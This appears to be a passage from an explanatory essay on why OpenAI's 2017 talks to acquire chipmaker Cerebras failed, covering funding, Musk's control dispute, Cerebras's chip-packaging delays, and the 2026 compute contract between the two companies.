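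TechCrunch's *$60B AI chip darling Cerebras almost died early on* reports that the talks fell through "amidst growing squabbling" among OpenAI's founders. That phrase is not a quotation from Feldman, whom TechCrunch interviewed, so the claim may come from his memory or from the same emails everyone else has read.

The quarrel came at the right time to explain why no deal followed, but it did not end OpenAI's relationship with Cerebras. Zilis told Musk in a note of 25 March 2018, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that Sutskever and his colleague Scott Gray "continue to spend a bunch of time with them". Musk had left the board by then, and OpenAI's leaders were free to revive the merger without him, but there is no record that they did.

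### Money

Zilis had suggested that the for-profit raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start, but a nonprofit could hope for much less. On 22 September, Brockman and Sutskever thought a serious effort could bring in hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman saw a definite path to only tens of millions. Altman also mentioned a possible $100 million connected with "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky, who later appears in the emails as a director of OpenAI. Holden disliked the move to a for-profit and might have given more to a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed.

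If the $65 million round that StartupIntros lists for June 2017 bought a fifth of Cerebras, investors valued the company at $325 million and would have expected more than that in a sale. Even if OpenAI had got Cerebras for nothing, it would have had to fund the company's operations. Feldman told TechCrunch that Cerebras was spending about $8 million a month by 2019, or about $96 million a year, which is two and a half times everything Musk gave OpenAI. If Altman's estimate of donations was right, OpenAI could have paid for Sutskever's 5,000 GPUs but not for Cerebras.

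Lack of money kept the plan from surviving as a nonprofit project but was not why it first failed, since the planned for-profit would have raised money and could have paid Cerebras's owners in shares. Cerebras also had its own investors, who kept funding it. Money became a serious obstacle only after OpenAI's founders fell out over the for-profit.

### The Tesla problem

A purchase by Tesla would have spared OpenAI the cost and also protected Musk's majority. If OpenAI's for-profit had merged with Cerebras and given Cerebras's shareholders 20% of the combined company, even a 60% stake for Musk would have shrunk to 48%. With Tesla as the buyer, his share of the new OpenAI would have stayed the same. No published message shows him reasoning this way, but it would explain why Sutskever believed the purchase would go through Tesla.

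The founders never settled who would own Cerebras, because Musk ended the talks in his reply on 20 September. But Sutskever and Brockman had raised ownership only as a minor concern, and in the same email they offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if Musk would keep working with them. Since they were willing to concede that much, they would probably have found a compromise on ownership.

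After breaking with OpenAI, Musk could have had Tesla make an offer for Cerebras on its own, but there is no sign that it did. He may never have been as keen on the purchase as Sutskever supposed, or he may have wanted Cerebras only as part of OpenAI, but the emails don't make clear which.

### A chip that did not work yet

After Cerebras had designed the chip and got the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make it, the hardest part was packaging, which means attaching the silicon to a circuit board, powering it, cooling it, and getting data in and out. Feldman told TechCrunch that the chip used 40 times as much power as anyone had used before. No supplier sold suitable parts, so the engineers worked by trial and error and destroyed many chips. A wafer could crack when they fastened it to the board, so they had to invent a machine that tightened 40 screws at once.

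Eclipse's *How an unreasonable pitch became the backbone of the reasoning era*, an account by one of Cerebras's early investors, quotes Feldman as saying that for 18 months between 2017 and 2019 the company could not make a single chip work. Every six weeks he had to tell his board "Not yet". By the time a chip ran in a computer, in July or August 2019 (Feldman has given both months), Cerebras had spent nearly $200 million on the problem. It delivered its first systems in 2020, according to the prospectus for its 2026 share offering. A buyer in September 2017 would have waited almost two years for one working chip, and longer for a product.

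OpenAI's founders didn't know this in 2017. Sutskever knew there was a risk, but nothing suggests that the due diligence put him off. He was still working with Cerebras six months later, when Zilis reported that the chip should be available to test in August 2018. The chip was about a year late. The technical difficulties therefore better explain why OpenAI did not try again in 2018 or 2019 than why the talks stopped in September 2017.

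### What OpenAI did instead

OpenAI's leaders kept looking for special hardware after September 2017. On 31 January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that over the next three years they had to build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team. He put the hardware first and said they had talked most about it and the data centre. In the same email he said he wanted to "try our best to remain a non-profit", although he reported that backers were much more willing to invest than to donate.

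They had also considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have sold digital tokens to the public. Zilis later described it as a way to buy compute in advance. Members of OpenAI's safety team objected to the idea, and Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

Musk preferred a merger with Tesla. By OpenAI's account, after the 2017 negotiations collapsed he proposed making the laboratory part of Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion, but the staff did not want to work there. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who was by then building up Tesla's AI group, made a similar argument to Musk on 31 January. He calculated that DeepMind, Google's other main AI laboratory, had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and that OpenAI could not raise money on that scale. He suggested that Tesla could be OpenAI's "cash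 cow", with OpenAI's researchers helping Tesla develop self-driving cars and the profits from the cars paying for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right".

Karpathy's plan was separate from the idea of Tesla buying Cerebras. Tesla would have taken over OpenAI, and the attraction was Tesla's income. OpenAI's leaders turned the plan down. Musk left the board on 20 February 2018, telling the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

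OpenAI had been renting computers from Google, the company it most wanted to beat, but by December Altman was arranging to move its computing to Microsoft. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit that capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Altman told Musk that he was already discussing a further investment of several billion dollars. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, about when Cerebras's chip first worked.

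Most of the earlier obstacles to buying Cerebras were gone by the spring of 2019. OpenAI had a for-profit company again, Musk was no longer there to dispute control or involve Tesla, and large investors were interested. Cerebras was running through its money and might have been willing to sell. But OpenAI had a supplier of working GPUs, and Cerebras was still reporting failures to its board. The control dispute probably stopped the deal in 2017, and the state of the chip, together with Microsoft's offer of both money and computers, probably kept anyone from reviving it.

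### The 2026 contract

OpenAI eventually became a Cerebras customer. According to Eclipse, its partner Lior Susan raised the subject with Altman in early 2025, when OpenAI was starting to struggle to meet demand. The two companies ran a pilot, then signed a contract on Christmas Eve. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported the announcement on 14 January. Cerebras would install and host 750 megawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI, measured by the electricity the computers draw, in stages through 2028. People familiar with the terms valued the deal at more than $10 billion.

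When Cerebras filed to sell shares to the public in April, it valued the contract at more than $20 billion, above the January figure, and revealed that OpenAI could add another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The January figure may have been too low. The firm commitment was still 750 megawatts, and the larger purchase that people sometimes describe is so far an option. In June, Cerebras (2026) again described a 750-megawatt deal worth more than $20 billion.

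OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants, which are rights to buy shares on agreed terms, for up to 33.4 million shares. TechCrunch calculated that 33.4 million shares were worth over $9 billion at the end of Cerebras's first week on the stock market. Claw Times, a less established news site, reported that OpenAI earns all the warrants only if it buys 2 gigawatts, which is the original 750 megawatts plus the full option.

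The warrants give OpenAI a financial interest in Cerebras but no say in running it, because they are for Class N shares, which carry no votes. Cerebras calculated in its prospectus that holders of its Class B shares, with 20 votes each, would have about 99.2% of the voting power after the offering, which raised $6.4 billion. OpenAI's influence comes from its contract, which is worth about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue of $510 million. Cerebras lists the loss of OpenAI's business among its main risks in the prospectus. The two companies have also agreed to design future models and chips together.

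The terms include a weaker version of the exclusive access that Sutskever had wanted in 2017. As part of the loan deal, Cerebras agreed not to sell to certain competitors of OpenAI. Feldman told TechCrunch that the restriction was "limited in time" and was meant to ensure OpenAI got its capacity. Cerebras can still deal with many others. Amazon's cloud business agreed in March 2026 to put Cerebras systems in its own data centres, and *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reported a deal with Microsoft in November.

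### Capacity to run models

The two deals also had different purposes. In 2017 OpenAI wanted faster training, so that researchers could run larger experiments in a week or so. The 2026 contract is mainly for inference, or running a finished model to answer users. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The computer has to read the model's weights from memory for each token, so memory speed limits how fast the answer appears.

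Cerebras's current, third-generation chip has 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer and can read from it at 21 petabytes a second. By Cerebras's figures, that is 2,625 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's comparable product, the B200. Real systems gain far less than that, partly because the largest models do not fit on one wafer and the chips still have to pass data to one another. Cerebras says its systems answer up to 15 times faster than leading GPU systems. That is a large difference for someone waiting for a program to write code, but in 2017 OpenAI had no chatbot and no users waiting for answers.

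The contract is good evidence that Sutskever was right about the design, but much weaker evidence that a merger would have worked. In 2025, OpenAI could test a finished product before ordering it. If Cerebras falls behind, OpenAI can leave the option unused and buy elsewhere, though its loan would be at risk. In 2017, it would have been risking the whole laboratory on an unsolved engineering problem, while still paying for GPUs because it could not put off its research until 2020.

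A merger could have let Sutskever and Gray shape the chip and its software around OpenAI's models from the beginning, and OpenAI would have owned a company that investors later valued at tens of billions of dollars. But it is far from certain that Cerebras would have become that valuable under OpenAI. Cerebras's founders write in the prospectus that the first two generations "struggled to find a home". Eclipse credits G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, with giving Cerebras the large orders it needed to learn how to build at scale. If OpenAI had kept the chips for itself, as Sutskever wanted, Cerebras could not have sold them to G42.
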